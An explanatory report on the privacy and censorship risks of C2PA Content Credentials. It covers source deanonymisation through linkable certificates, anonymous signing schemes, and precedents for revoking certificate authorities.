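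### A weak credential may be worse than none

Boltz has already seen checking tools warn people about honest pictures. One of the Carter Center's two apps was commercial, and the other was a free open-source app from the human rights field. When he put pictures from the free app through Adobe's and Microsoft's checking sites, both warned that the credential's origin was "unknown", because the app's certificate was not on their lists. He expected the warnings to confuse people and make them distrust the pictures, but the project did not measure viewers' reactions.

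Feng, Ritchie and colleagues had come close to testing Boltz's prediction in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often helped people doubt deceptive pictures. But when it was marked incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing truthful ones, because they confused the state of the record with the truth of the picture. An unlisted certificate is a different fault from an invalid record, although C2PA's older design guidance labelled both "invalid". The experiment therefore makes the prediction plausible but does not quite confirm it.

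The World Privacy Forum uses his account to support the broader claim that content is judged less favorably when it lacks C2PA signals. But its main example is also a picture with an untrusted signature rather than no signature. The evidence of distrust is stronger for pictures with a credential that a tool rejects than for pictures that never had one.

This gives users of small apps an incentive to strip credentials from their pictures. An observer whose picture triggers the "unknown" warning could remove the warning by sending the picture through WhatsApp, which deletes the credential and leaves an ordinary photograph. The observer's own organisation would then lose a signature it could have checked.

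## Can a source prove a photograph is real and stay anonymous?

Some people strip credentials from their pictures for their own safety, because a credential can lead back to the photographer. Suppose an engineer at the failed dam photographed cracks in its wall a week before the flood and now wants a newspaper to publish the picture. The dam's owner will probably call it an AI fake, and a camera credential would help rebut that. But the owner will also try to find out who took the picture, and the credential may help with that even if it contains no name.

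### Two photographs, one phone

Suppose the engineer's phone signs every picture with the same certificate. In March the engineer posted a picture of a birthday cake on LinkedIn, which kept credentials when Boltz tested it in 2024. In June the newspaper publishes the picture of the cracks with its credential intact. If *c*(*m*) is the certificate that signed credential *m*, then

Linked(*m*₁, *m*₂) holds if *c*(*m*₁) = *c*(*m*₂).

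The owner's staff can download every picture that the dam's 200 employees have posted publicly and look for one with the same certificate as the newspaper's photograph. A short program could compare the certificates in seconds, and the staff wouldn't need a court order or any help from the phone's maker. A match would be hard to deny, since only that phone should be able to sign with that key.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes the type of certificate that C2PA requires as "inescapably linkable". The issuing authority can always recognise a certificate, and everyone else can recognise it if the signer uses it twice. *C2PA Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recommends that the coalition treat linkability as a threat in its own right. A journalist may want readers to see all their news pictures as a set, without family pictures from the same camera.

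Most platforms strip credentials on upload, which has so far protected people by accident. From January, California's ban on stripping them will leave more certificates online where they can be searched. The law defines the provenance data that platforms must keep to exclude details that could reasonably identify a user. But the ban also covers digital signatures, and nobody can check a signature without the key in its certificate.

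This problem is older than credentials. Forensic researchers showed in 2006 that each camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in its pictures, which can link them even when the files contain no metadata. Comparing certificates is easier because it needs only a text search. The noise method needs statistical analysis and usually several sample pictures, and heavy compression weakens it.

### Clues in the record and on the servers

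A credential can also include latitude, longitude, altitude and the time of capture. Since version 2.0, the assertions that the standard defines "cannot include explicit personally identifiable information", according to C2PA (2024). A home's coordinates don't count as explicit, but several pictures taken there in the evening would show where the photographer lives. Ordinary metadata has already exposed people this way. In 2012 *Vice* published a photograph of the fugitive software entrepreneur John McAfee without removing the location data, which showed that he was in Guatemala.

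No single file has to contain a revealing detail. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a study from July 2026, describes a government that collects an activist photographer's credentials over several months and uses them to map the photographer's movements. If *N* people use the same signing tool and a fraction *p*ᵢ of them fit each independent clue, about

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

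people remain as suspects. An app with 50,000 users may seem anonymous enough. If one in a hundred of them lives near the dam, and one in fifty of those works there, only ten are left. The owner's door records could reduce the ten to one.

Server logs can also help identify a source. When a camera requests a trusted timestamp, the time-stamping authority receives a hash and, unless the camera hides it, the sender's network address. The authority never receives the picture, but the timestamp in the published file contains the same hash, so anyone who obtains the authority's log can search it for the hash and find the address. A phone that creates timestamps offline, as the Pixel 10 can, leaves no such entry.

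Checking a photograph can also expose the viewer, because their software may ask the certificate authority's server whether the certificate is still valid. C2PA made this query optional for privacy, but the WITNESS study criticizes the standard for having no consent mechanism and not requiring software to tell people about the request. Giving each picture its own certificate protects the photographer but exposes the viewer more, because the query then reveals which picture they are checking.

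Deleting the credential may not be enough, either. A program can store a copy of the record online so that it can be recovered if the original is stripped from the file. The copy is indexed by a watermark or a fingerprint, a number calculated from how the picture looks. If the engineer removes the record from the file, the newspaper's readers might still recover the stored copy, including the location. C2PA warns that people may be able to find earlier versions with sensitive information this way. It advises makers to leave this feature off unless the creator chooses it, and to let creators delete stored records.

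Few such stores existed when the World Privacy Forum studied them in 2025, although one large content delivery network was automatically storing images with their credentials. One prototype used a distributed file system, where other people may hold copies that the creator cannot delete. In its own assessment, C2PA says there is a high chance that records will never disappear. It gives the example of activists in Afghanistan who tried to remove their faces and personal details from the internet.

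### Names out, names back in

Early versions of the standard let a credential identify the people who made a picture. Version 2.0 ended this in January 2024 by allowing only hardware or software to sign credentials. Its drafters, who called this a "philosophical change", wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it, partly to avoid exposing people at risk.

Many photographers and publishers still wanted their names on their work. About a month later, a new group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), started writing separate rules for names. It approved version 1.0 of its *Identity Assertion* on 9 September 2024 and became part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards body, in March 2025. An identity assertion goes inside a Content Credential and lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file.

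A later draft added services called identity claims aggregators. A photographer proves their identity to one or more providers, such as a social network or a company that checks passports. The aggregator collects the results and issues a credential tying those identities to each picture the photographer signs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG ID* shows an example issued by an Adobe service, with fields for a username, a web address, the provider's name and the time of the check. Accepted proofs include government identity documents, control of a website and membership of a professional organisation. If the photographer uses an identity document, the name in the assertion must match the name on the document.

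The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* of a discussion on identity argues that audiences need to be able to check who made a picture as well as how it was made. A name that stays attached to the file is useful to photographers whose work other people steal and to newsrooms that impostors imitate.

The standard makes identity assertions optional, but an employer, a distributor or a government can still demand one from a photographer, and C2PA's rules don't forbid that. An aggregator can also link names to files, which gives an official or a thief another place to look for a source.

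A more private identity credential would only partly help. It could let the engineer reveal an employer and job title while hiding a name. But Paquin notes in *Signer privacy* that the product's ordinary signature covers the whole record, including the identity assertion. If that signature uses the phone's only certificate, the birthday cake photo still identifies the engineer.

### What redaction leaves behind

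C2PA lets a program remove some of the information in an earlier credential. The program overwrites an assertion with zeros and lists the removal in its own signed claim, according to Trust over IP (2024). The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the hashes of the assertions, not the assertions themselves. When an assertion no longer matches its hash, a validator checks that the newer claim declares the removal and accepts the rest.

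The picture desk could therefore remove the location from the engineer's photograph and still publish a valid record from the camera. C2PA forbids removing the list of actions or the hash that ties the record to the image. The desk would also have to keep the camera's certificate and signature, because nobody could check the record without them. As a result, redaction cannot hide that the same phone also photographed the cake.

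If an editor blurs a worker's face, the camera's credential may still contain a thumbnail that shows the face. The thumbnail is easy to forget, but the editor has to redact the assertion that contains it as well.

The hash that remains in the claim can also give away what the editor removed. Suppose the owner knows that the photographer stood somewhere within a square kilometre during a particular hour, and can work out everything else in the assertion. At a resolution of one metre and one second, there are

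1,000,000 × 3,600 = 3.6 billion

possible assertions. A good graphics card can hash them all in seconds, and the one that matches gives the exact place and time. The signing program can prevent this by adding a long random number to the assertion before hashing it, which the standard allows. The engineer has no easy way to know whether the phone did so.

C2PA's guidance for product makers also describes encrypting an assertion instead of deleting it. A newsroom could then keep the camera details and disclose them only to a court. This creates one more key for somebody to guard, and it doesn't hide the certificate either.

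### The WITNESS scenarios

The July study uses these weaknesses in seven fictional scenarios about journalists, filmmakers and human rights workers. About thirty experts reviewed it. WITNESS groups the causes into regulatory misuse, "architectural capture" and implementation failures.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker installs a program that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches these account details to every file she exports, and the switch to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

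In another scenario, a human rights organisation keeps its staff's identities out of footage from a war zone, but signs its work in its own name in places where staff face less danger. Both sets of files contain the signature of the same unusual tool. A government uses a service that indexes credentials to match the footage to the organisation's public archive, and so identifies the organisation. The government already knows where the organisation works, which is enough to find the people who filmed.

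The table includes these two and four others. The last comes from an account by Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trademark attorneys.

| Who is at risk | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A filmmaker with one sensitive clip | The editing program attaches her name | Identity switched on by default |
| A reporter investigating officials | An "anti-disinformation" law ties her identity to her tools | A law that requires identity |
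| A local newsroom working through a foreign partner | The record reveals its part in the story | A history that survives publication |
| An anonymous video maker | Provenance rules defeat his precautions | A provenance mandate |
| Human rights workers in a war zone | A tool's signature matches a public archive | Searchable credentials and a tool with few users |
| A person who verifies content online | They miss out on a role because the government dislikes the content they checked | Records of who checked what |

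Fiction can show that a harm is possible but not how often it occurs. The filmmaker's case is the most convincing because it requires only a badly chosen default, not a hostile government or technical skill. The war zone case requires a large searchable index, which would have been hard to find in 2025 but becomes more likely as more companies store credentials. WITNESS considers deliberate abuse a less likely danger in the near term than a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding them.

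People inside the industry share some of these concerns. In *Provenance Without Surveillance* (2026), Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi call provenance "inherently dual-use" because the metadata that makes content more transparent can also expose a person's identity or device. All three work at Meta, which sits on C2PA's Steering Committee. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a talk at a conference for film and television engineers, reported substantial privacy weaknesses, particularly in news organisations.

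WITNESS's study sets out "red lines" and governance mechanisms for institutions to adopt before the harm occurs. It doesn't recommend abandoning credentials. At the launch, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure". Jacobo Castellanos, the study's lead author, called for governments, standards bodies, journalists and technology companies to work together while the system is still taking shape.

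The scenarios need different remedies. Software could protect the filmmaker by leaving her identity out of the record and showing her the record before each export. C2PA's guidance already recommends such a preview, so its conformance program could test whether products provide one. The human rights workers need a signature that many other people also use. No technical rule can protect the reporter from a law that requires her name, because a product that obeyed the law could still follow the standard.

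### When the state issues the certificate

C2PA itself has warned about such laws. An earlier edition of its harms assessment noted that some governments issue digital certificates to all their citizens, who might use them to sign pictures. It warned that these certificates "may be used to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists" when combined with weak limits on surveillance or with laws that attach journalists' identities to what they post.

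Estonia's identity cards, for example, contain a signing certificate with the holder's name and personal code, which includes the date of birth. The cards work well for contracts and tax returns, where the other party needs to know who signed. But an engineer who used one to sign the picture of the cracks would reveal their name and date of birth to the dam's owner.

The C2PA edition for version 2.0 drops this warning from its advice to small media. It says instead that states might abuse the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches". The change made some sense at the time, since people could no longer sign the core record. But CAWG has since allowed identity assertions based on government documents, so a state could require every journalist to attach one based on a national identity card, without any change to C2PA's standard. In June 2024 C2PA assigned high severity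 and moderate likelihood to laws that force journalists to identify themselves.

Press freedom groups want both reliable provenance and protection for sources. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders launched with partners in November 2023, asks news outlets to use, whenever possible, tools that guarantee the origin of what they publish. A newspaper can do this by checking the engineer's original, removing the phone's credential and publishing the picture under its own signature.

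That is ordinary source protection, and it needs no new technology. Readers have to trust the newspaper instead of checking the camera's signature themselves, and the engineer has to trust that nobody will seize or steal the newspaper's files. This approach doesn't help a source whom no newsroom will talk to.

### Signing without being recognised

Cryptographers have several ways to let a source prove more than this directly to the public. Two are already available in products. The Pixel 10 uses a separate certificate for each picture, and Apple uses a shared signature on every reference image. Both stop strangers from linking two pictures by their signatures, but the engineer still has to trust how the company handles its own records. Paquin points out that an authority can recognise every one-use certificate it has issued.

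A manufacturer could also put the same signing key in many devices. It then couldn't tell from a signature which device had produced it. Makers of security keys for logging in to websites do something similar, and the usual advice is to share one certificate among at least 100,000 devices. But a thief who extracts the signing key from one device can imitate any device that shares it.

Group signatures avoid the shared secret. Every member *i* has a different key *sk*ᵢ, but a validator checks all their signatures against one group public key, *gpk*:

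Verify(*gpk*, *C*, *s*) = true.

The check shows that some member signed claim *C*, but not which one. In the classic design, a manager holds an opening key *ok* and can compute Open(*ok*, *s*) = *i*, which identifies the signer *i* from the signature *s*. The engineer would be anonymous to everyone except the manager and anyone who could pressure the manager.

Paquin has built a prototype with a related method called BBS, which the internet's main standards body is working to standardise. An issuer signs a credential that lists facts about its holder. For each picture, the holder derives a fresh proof that reveals only the chosen facts and works only for that picture. A photographer could prove that they belong to an agency without the agency being able to tell which member took the picture. The dam's engineer could show that the picture came from an employee, and even the employer that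 issued the credential couldn't trace it. With only 200 employees, though, the picture itself might reveal who took it.

C2PA doesn't support BBS signatures, so Paquin built a second prototype that keeps the camera's ordinary certificate. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The phone signs the photo as usual, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the record with a proof that nobody has altered the file, that the signer's certificate was valid when the software processed it, and that the certificate came from a trusted authority. The proof can also hide which of a group of trusted authorities issued the certificate. Phone makers wouldn't have to change how they manage keys, but current validators cannot read the result.

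An edited photograph needs a further proof, because a cropped picture no longer matches what the camera signed. VerITAS, by Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh at Stanford, proves that a published picture differs from a signed original only by permitted edits, such as cropping, without revealing the original. They reported that a proof for a 30-megapixel photograph took about 13 minutes when the signer had as little computing power as a camera. That is too slow for a live feed but tolerable for an investigation. VerITAS hides the pixels that the editor removed but not the camera's public key, so the engineer would need to combine it with one of the other methods.

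| Method | Who could still unmask the source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The newsroom signs instead | The newsroom, or someone who gets its files | Available now |
| A new certificate for each picture | The issuer, if it keeps records | On the Pixel 10 |
| One company signature on every picture | The company, from its private record | On the iPhone 18 Pro |
| One key in many devices | Nobody from the signature alone | Used for login keys; risky for cameras |
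| Group signature | The group's manager | Not in C2PA's standard |
| BBS proof | Nobody from the proof alone | Prototype; needs a change to the standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the certificate | Anyone who has the original file | Prototype; validators cannot read it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the edits | Anyone who recognises the camera's key | Research system |

In this table, "nobody" refers only to what the cryptography reveals. The angle of the shot, the sensor's noise or the network address used to send the file could still identify the engineer.

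### Singling out one bad device

Perfect anonymity would also protect forgers. If nobody can tell which phone signed a picture, there is no way to revoke only the phone that signs AI images. A manufacturer that shares a key among 100,000 phones would have to withdraw trust from the other 99,999 to stop that one. Paquin's comparison doesn't cover revocation. Hiding a certificate's serial number makes the problem harder because a validator needs the number to look up whether the certificate has been revoked.

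Enhanced Privacy ID, which Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li described in 2007, is a partial solution. Intel used it for years to let its processors prove that they were genuine. Each device has a secret number *f*. For every signature, the device picks a random base *B*, calculates *K* = *B*ᶠ in a mathematical group where calculating *f* from *B* and *K* is impractical, and publishes *B* and *K*. Because the base changes each time, nobody can tell that two signatures came from the same device.

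If a thief extracts *f* and an investigator finds it, a validator can test whether *K* = *B*ᶠ for any picture, old or new, and reject those that match. But the same test links every genuine picture the owner took with that phone. The test also wouldn't have helped against the Nikon and Pixel forgeries, because the key never left the device.

For such cases, the list keeper publishes the pair (*B*′, *K*′) from a known forgery. Whenever a phone signs, it must prove that its secret didn't produce that pair. The phone that made the forgery can't, and no one learns which phone it is or who owns it. The proofs take up more space as the list grows. At about 200 bytes each, proofs for ten thousand known forgeries would add two megabytes to every photograph. An offline phone wouldn't know about the latest entries. More seriously, pictures signed before the forgery came to light contain no proof about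 it, so the forger's earlier fakes would remain trusted.

Revoking those as well requires a record that links a device's pictures. The record doesn't have to include the owner's name, and a key holder could encrypt it so that no single body can open it. Suppose five organisations in different countries each hold a share of the key, and any four must agree to open the record. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving in to an improper demand, the demand would succeed only about 0.7% of the time. If each independently approved a proper request 90% of the time, about 92% of proper requests would succeed. These figures are invented, and the five would be less independent if one powerful government could pressure them all. Even so, splitting the key is safer for the engineer than letting a single company open the record.

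Revocation can still expose people. If a maker revokes every photograph from one device and publishes a list that identifies each photograph, anyone who compares successive lists may see which ones the maker revoked together. An engineer whose phone the maker had wrongly flagged would lose the proof that the cracks in the dam were real, and the dam's owner might identify the engineer from the birthday cake photograph in the same update.

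## Can the power to revoke become a power to censor?

A mistaken revocation would harm the dam's engineer, but a key holder could also cause the same harm deliberately. A government that wants people to doubt the photograph of the cracks could press whoever controls trust in the phone, the newspaper's certificate or the authority above them to revoke that trust. Checking tools would then cast doubt on a true picture, and the government wouldn't have to delete it or prove it false.

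As of December 2026, there is no established case of anyone using revocation to censor a journalist. The best-known mass revocation of camera certificates, Nikon's in 2025, followed a real security fault. It also affected people whose cameras didn't have the fault, because Nikon switched off its online verification for every model, according to heise's *Photo news*. The lack of known abuse is only mildly reassuring, because an abusive revocation could easily go unnoticed. Few newsrooms sign their pictures, few readers check them, and no public register records every revocation with the reason for it.

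The case for concern therefore rests on the system's design and on what has happened in similar systems. C2PA itself names the web's certificate system as a model for its trust list and calls the approach "effective".

### How browser makers have used the power

If a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, the browser's users eventually see a warning instead of the page when they visit any site that depends on that authority. Browser makers have used this power against companies and states.

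| Case | Who decided | Published grounds | Speed | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Browser makers, then the Dutch government | Concealed break-in, unknown number of false certificates, real attacks | Days after the attack became public | None in practice; bankrupt within a month |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Google and Mozilla | It gave an unsupervised company the power to vouch for any site | 12 days from discovery to Google's decision | Apply again |
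| Kazakhstan's state certificate, 2019 | Mozilla, Google and other browser makers | Interception of citizens' traffic | Weeks after the first reports | None announced |
| Entrust, 2024 | Google, then Mozilla | Years of broken rules and promises | More than four months' notice | Rebuild trust with the same companies |

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for ordinary websites and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) investigated its collapse for the Dutch interior ministry. An intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011 and was issuing false certificates by 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find. Somebody then used a certificate it had missed, for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August,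 when a Gmail user posted on a Google forum about a browser warning.

Mozilla dropped DigiNotar within days. It explained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that the company had kept quiet for six weeks, that attackers were using the fake certificates, and that nobody could tell how many existed. Because of this uncertainty, Mozilla couldn't just block the known fakes. The intruder had tampered with the logs, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar's software might have produced fake certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones.

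The Dutch government asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services, because it believed the break-in hadn't affected them. Mozilla agreed, but the government withdrew its assurance within days, after an audit. In a comment on the announcement, a reader complained that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and that outside parties should decide such cases. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That reply is weaker for photographs, because photographers can't choose the software strangers use to view their pictures.

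#### Refusing a state's authority

In 2015, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which the Cyberspace Administration of China administers, gave the Egyptian company MCS a test certificate that let it vouch for any website in the world. MCS put the key in a firewall that intercepted connections on its own network, including some to Google. Google found out on 20 March and announced on 1 April that its products would stop recognising CNNIC (Langley, 2015, *Maintaining digital certificate security*). Google did not believe that anyone had used the certificates outside MCS's test network. CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called the decision "unacceptable and unintelligible".

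Both browser makers tried to spare CNNIC's existing customers. Google used a published list to keep accepting their certificates for a limited time. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) announced that the company would refuse only certificates dated 1 April or later. Because CNNIC wrote those dates itself, Mozilla asked it for a full list of current certificates and threatened further action if a backdated one turned up.

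Critics could suspect that politics influenced the penalty. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) compares the case with three earlier ones, which helps to test this suspicion. Trustwave, a commercial authority, received no specific penalty for knowingly issuing two certificates so that a company could intercept traffic on its own network. TurkTrust had issued similar certificates by mistake, and Mozilla delayed one of TurkTrust's applications for about five months. When part of the French government intercepted traffic with a certificate from the state's own authority, Mozilla restricted that authority to French domains.

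Mozilla penalised CNNIC more heavily than all three. It explained that CNNIC had broken its own published rules after confirming several times that it understood Mozilla's. A sceptic may still ask why France kept a restricted place while China lost the right to issue any new certificates that Firefox would accept. Because Mozilla published its comparison, the sceptic can argue the point from evidence. Mozilla's policy didn't require this openness, since it allowed the company to remove any certificate "at any time and for any reason".

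There is little sign that the decision harmed journalists. The Committee to Protect Journalists welcomed it in *Google, Mozilla revoke authority of CNNIC after breach of trust* (2015), because failures like CNNIC's put journalists at greater risk. The censorship came from the Chinese side, where almost all reports about the removal disappeared from websites, according to GreatFire's *CNNIC censors news about their own statement* (2015).

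Kazakhstan tried to get around the browser makers' lists. In July 2019, internet providers there told customers to install a government certificate, which allowed the interception of traffic to some three dozen popular sites. *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (Whalley, 2019) explained that Chrome normally respects certificates people install themselves, so that companies can inspect their own traffic. Google and Mozilla made an exception and blocked this one even on devices where the owner had installed it. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) justified the block by saying that users had no "meaningful choice". When the government tried again in December 2020, Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft all moved to block its certificate, according to *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (Erwin and Wilson, 2020).

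The same thing could happen with photographs, since C2PA recommends that validators let users add authorities. A state could order its citizens to add one, then use it to sign false pictures of the dam. Validator makers could block that authority, as the browser makers did. But they could also block an authority that a human rights group had asked its supporters to add.

#### Removing a company for poor compliance

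Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises by Entrust. Neither Google nor Mozilla accused the company of intercepting anything. Entrust admitted mistakes, including giving customers extra time beyond the industry's five-day deadline for revoking faulty certificates. But its response, Wilkinson's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), described some of the faults as "non-security related".

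Entrust had more opportunity to defend itself than DigiNotar or CNNIC. Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's list of authorities, asked the company for a report by 7 June and invited public comment on it. Mozilla waited until 31 July to decide. Wilson wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024) that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken. Google eventually gave 138 days' notice and Mozilla 122. Entrust could also keep serving customers by vetting their applications for SSL.com, which issued the certificates.

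Google's standard is that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. This is reasonable for the web, where a site can switch to one of dozens of other authorities. For photographs, it would count heavily against small authorities. An authority that serves a human rights app with 2,000 users has little value to the average viewer, so even a minor fault could justify removing it. A censor would only have to find and report such a fault. The report could be accurate, and C2PA could act on it without knowing the censor's motive.

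### Europe's limit on the browsers

The European Union has tried to restrict browser makers' power to refuse certificates. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that browsers be required to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which identify the organisation behind a site and are issued by companies that national authorities supervise. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) connects these certificates with data protection law, because people need to know who is handling their data. Supporters of the proposal also objected that browser makers were setting the rules for a public service without public control.

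The browser makers and their allies feared that governments would force browsers to trust bad certificate authorities. Erwin, Gahnberg and colleagues (2021), from Mozilla and the Internet Society, warned that browsers might have to accept authorities that fell short of industry practice. By November 2023 the dispute centred on Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) argued that the article could hold back web security "for decades". An industry letter published by Mozilla (2023) objected that browsers might have to accept authorities they had already refused.

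Scientists and civil society groups made the related point that if one country approved a bad authority, by mistake or deliberately, people throughout the EU would be exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* quotes their open letter. Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) predicted that separate territorial systems under government control would replace a global one run by independent bodies.

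The final law took effect in May 2024 with a narrow exception. *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures*, reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), lets a browser maker act against qualified certificates only if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, and the certificate's issuer and holder in writing. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should keep its status, asks the browser maker to end the measures.

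DigiNotar's break-in would easily have qualified for this exception, and CNNIC's loss of control over a powerful certificate probably would have too. Entrust's missed deadlines and broken promises might not have, because Google and Mozilla did not cite a breach. Such a rule makes it harder to remove an authority for bad reasons, but also harder to remove a careless one before its carelessness leads to a disaster.

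The argument over the details has continued. Bitkom's *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a paper from the German digital industry association, argued that approved issuers should not also have to join a browser maker's own program. ANF AC's *New European standards for QWAC/QWAC PSD2 and shorter TLS certificates in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells certificates, gave March 2026 as the expected start date for the EU's technical rules. Mozilla has since partly complied. Keeler's entry in its public bug tracker, *enable QWACs by default on desktop*, records that developers turned on the checking and display of qualified certificates for Firefox 153.

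Article 45a doesn't apply to photographs. If lawmakers copied it for them, C2PA could not drop the news agency's certificate authority for vague reasons, and a public body would examine any removal. But C2PA would also have to accept every authority that a member state had approved, including one that would sign forgeries for its own government. Lawmakers could instead require reasons and outside review before a removal, without letting states force an authority onto the list.

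### A flood cannot be photographed again

Losing a certificate can do more lasting harm to a photograph than to a website. A website's operator can often install a certificate from another authority within hours. Visitors then see the same pages as before, and the old certificate no longer matters. The news agency can also sign its photograph of the flooded street again, but the new signature would show only that the agency had the file on the day it signed. It could not replace the camera's signature from the day of the flood, and the agency cannot retake the photograph after the water has gone.

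Removals are also less disruptive on the web because website certificates expire quickly. Ayer (2024) explains in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that certificates could last at most 398 days when browser makers dropped Entrust. Everything Entrust had issued before Mozilla's cut-off would therefore expire by 2 January 2026, and Mozilla could then delete Entrust's entries without breaking any site. An archive has no date after which its old certificates are no longer needed, because a court in 2040 might want to check the engineer's picture of the cracks.

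In its security guidance, C2PA says that software can validate a credential "indefinitely", even if the signer's certificate later expires or is revoked. This mainly applies to the cryptographic check, since a photograph with a valid credential still loses its trusted label if C2PA stops trusting the authority that issued the certificate.

A list could prevent this by recording a cut-off date for each authority it drops. If *t*(*m*) is the time in a picture's trusted timestamp and *d* is the cut-off date, then a picture from a dropped authority keeps its label when

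Valid(*m*) holds and *t*(*m*) < *d*.

#### Ten thousand photographs and one authority

Suppose a human rights group has an archive of 10,000 photographs from many contributors, all signed with certificates from the same authority. Of these, 9,000 have trusted timestamps. The other 1,000 come from photographers who had no internet connection and never added one. C2PA stops trusting the authority after discovering that an intruder has been issuing false certificates for 60 days. The archive received 300 timestamped photographs in that time, and 20 of them are forgeries, but nobody knows which 20.

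Suppose C2PA lets the group review each picture, and a reviewer takes 15 minutes per picture, wrongly rejects 2% of genuine pictures and wrongly accepts 10% of forgeries.

| Rule for existing pictures | Genuine pictures that lose the label | Forgeries that keep it | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become untrusted | 9,980 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those stamped before the removal stay trusted | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
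| Only those stamped before the break-in stay trusted | 1,280 | 0 | 0 |
| A reviewer examines every picture | About 200 | 2 | 2,500 |
| Break-in date first, then review of the rest | About 26 | 2 | 325 |

Removing trust from everything catches all the forgeries, but it also removes trust from nearly 500 genuine pictures for each forgery. Reviewing all 10,000 pictures would take one person more than a year. Combining a cut-off date with a review of the doubtful pictures works best here, and the review would take 325 hours, or about eight weeks' work. The error rates are invented, and reviewers would probably do worse with pictures whose photographers have died or gone into hiding.

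Suppose there was no intruder and a government arranged the removal because it disliked the archive. Under the first rule, that one decision discredits all 10,000 pictures. If C2PA uses the removal date as the cut-off, the 9,000 timestamped pictures stay trusted, and the government mainly stops the group from adding more. The rule for old pictures therefore determines how useful revocation is to a censor. The choice of date matters just as much, because a government that could move the cut-off back to the week before the flood could discredit every picture of the flood and leave the rest alone. C2PA would need to publish its evidence for any backdated cut-off.

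Certificates have been spared case by case before. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the Dutch tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates after most others had gone, adding security measures and accepting the remaining risk. An archive could also prepare for a removal by publishing one hash calculated from all its records. It could later prove that any picture was already in the collection, without having revealed the pictures or their contributors.

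#### Cut-off dates need software that reads them

Ayer found that much of the software that uses Mozilla's list could not handle Entrust's cut-off date. Some programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while others would reject even the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep valid. Photograph validators would have the same problem if their copy of the trust list contained only certificates, without cut-off dates. They could keep or delete an authority, but could not accept only its older pictures. C2PA would need to put the dates in the list and test whether validators apply them.

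A cut-off can be harder to evade with photographs than with websites. Ayer points out that a website certificate authority can evade one by writing an earlier date in its certificates. A photograph's trusted timestamp can come from a different company, so a dishonest certificate authority would need that company's help to backdate it.

The advantage disappears when one company provides both certificates and timestamps, as SSL.com does. Apple's action against Entrust covered timestamps as well as website certificates, according to Entrust's competitor DigiCert. An archive that relied on one company for both could lose the signature and the evidence of its date together. C2PA's design allows more than one timestamp, so the group could get a second one from a company in another country, but only before the certificate expires. Programs can also store proof that the certificate was in good standing.

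### How a government could reach a key holder

A censor only needs power over somebody who controls the trust list. Governments have already used at least four kinds of pressure on technology companies.

The most direct way to censor through revocation is a court order. In 2017 an American court ruled against Sci-Hub, a website that distributes research papers without their publishers' permission, and ordered companies to stop working with it. The following year Comodo, a certificate authority, cited the order when it revoked the site's certificates. Sci-Hub is not a news organisation, and the court had found that it infringed copyright. But Comodo revoked the certificates because of what the site published, not because of a stolen key or a false application, which makes the case the closest known precedent for censorship by revocation. A newspaper that lost a case over leaked documents could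 face a similar order against the certificate it uses to sign its photographs.

Sanctions are quicker, because a government can impose them without a trial. The United States sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups in September 2025, and YouTube deleted their channels soon afterwards, along with more than 700 videos. A certificate authority subject to American law would probably have to stop serving a sanctioned group. C2PA could hardly ignore such sanctions either, because it is a project of an American non-profit and at least seven of the eleven companies on its Steering Committee are American.

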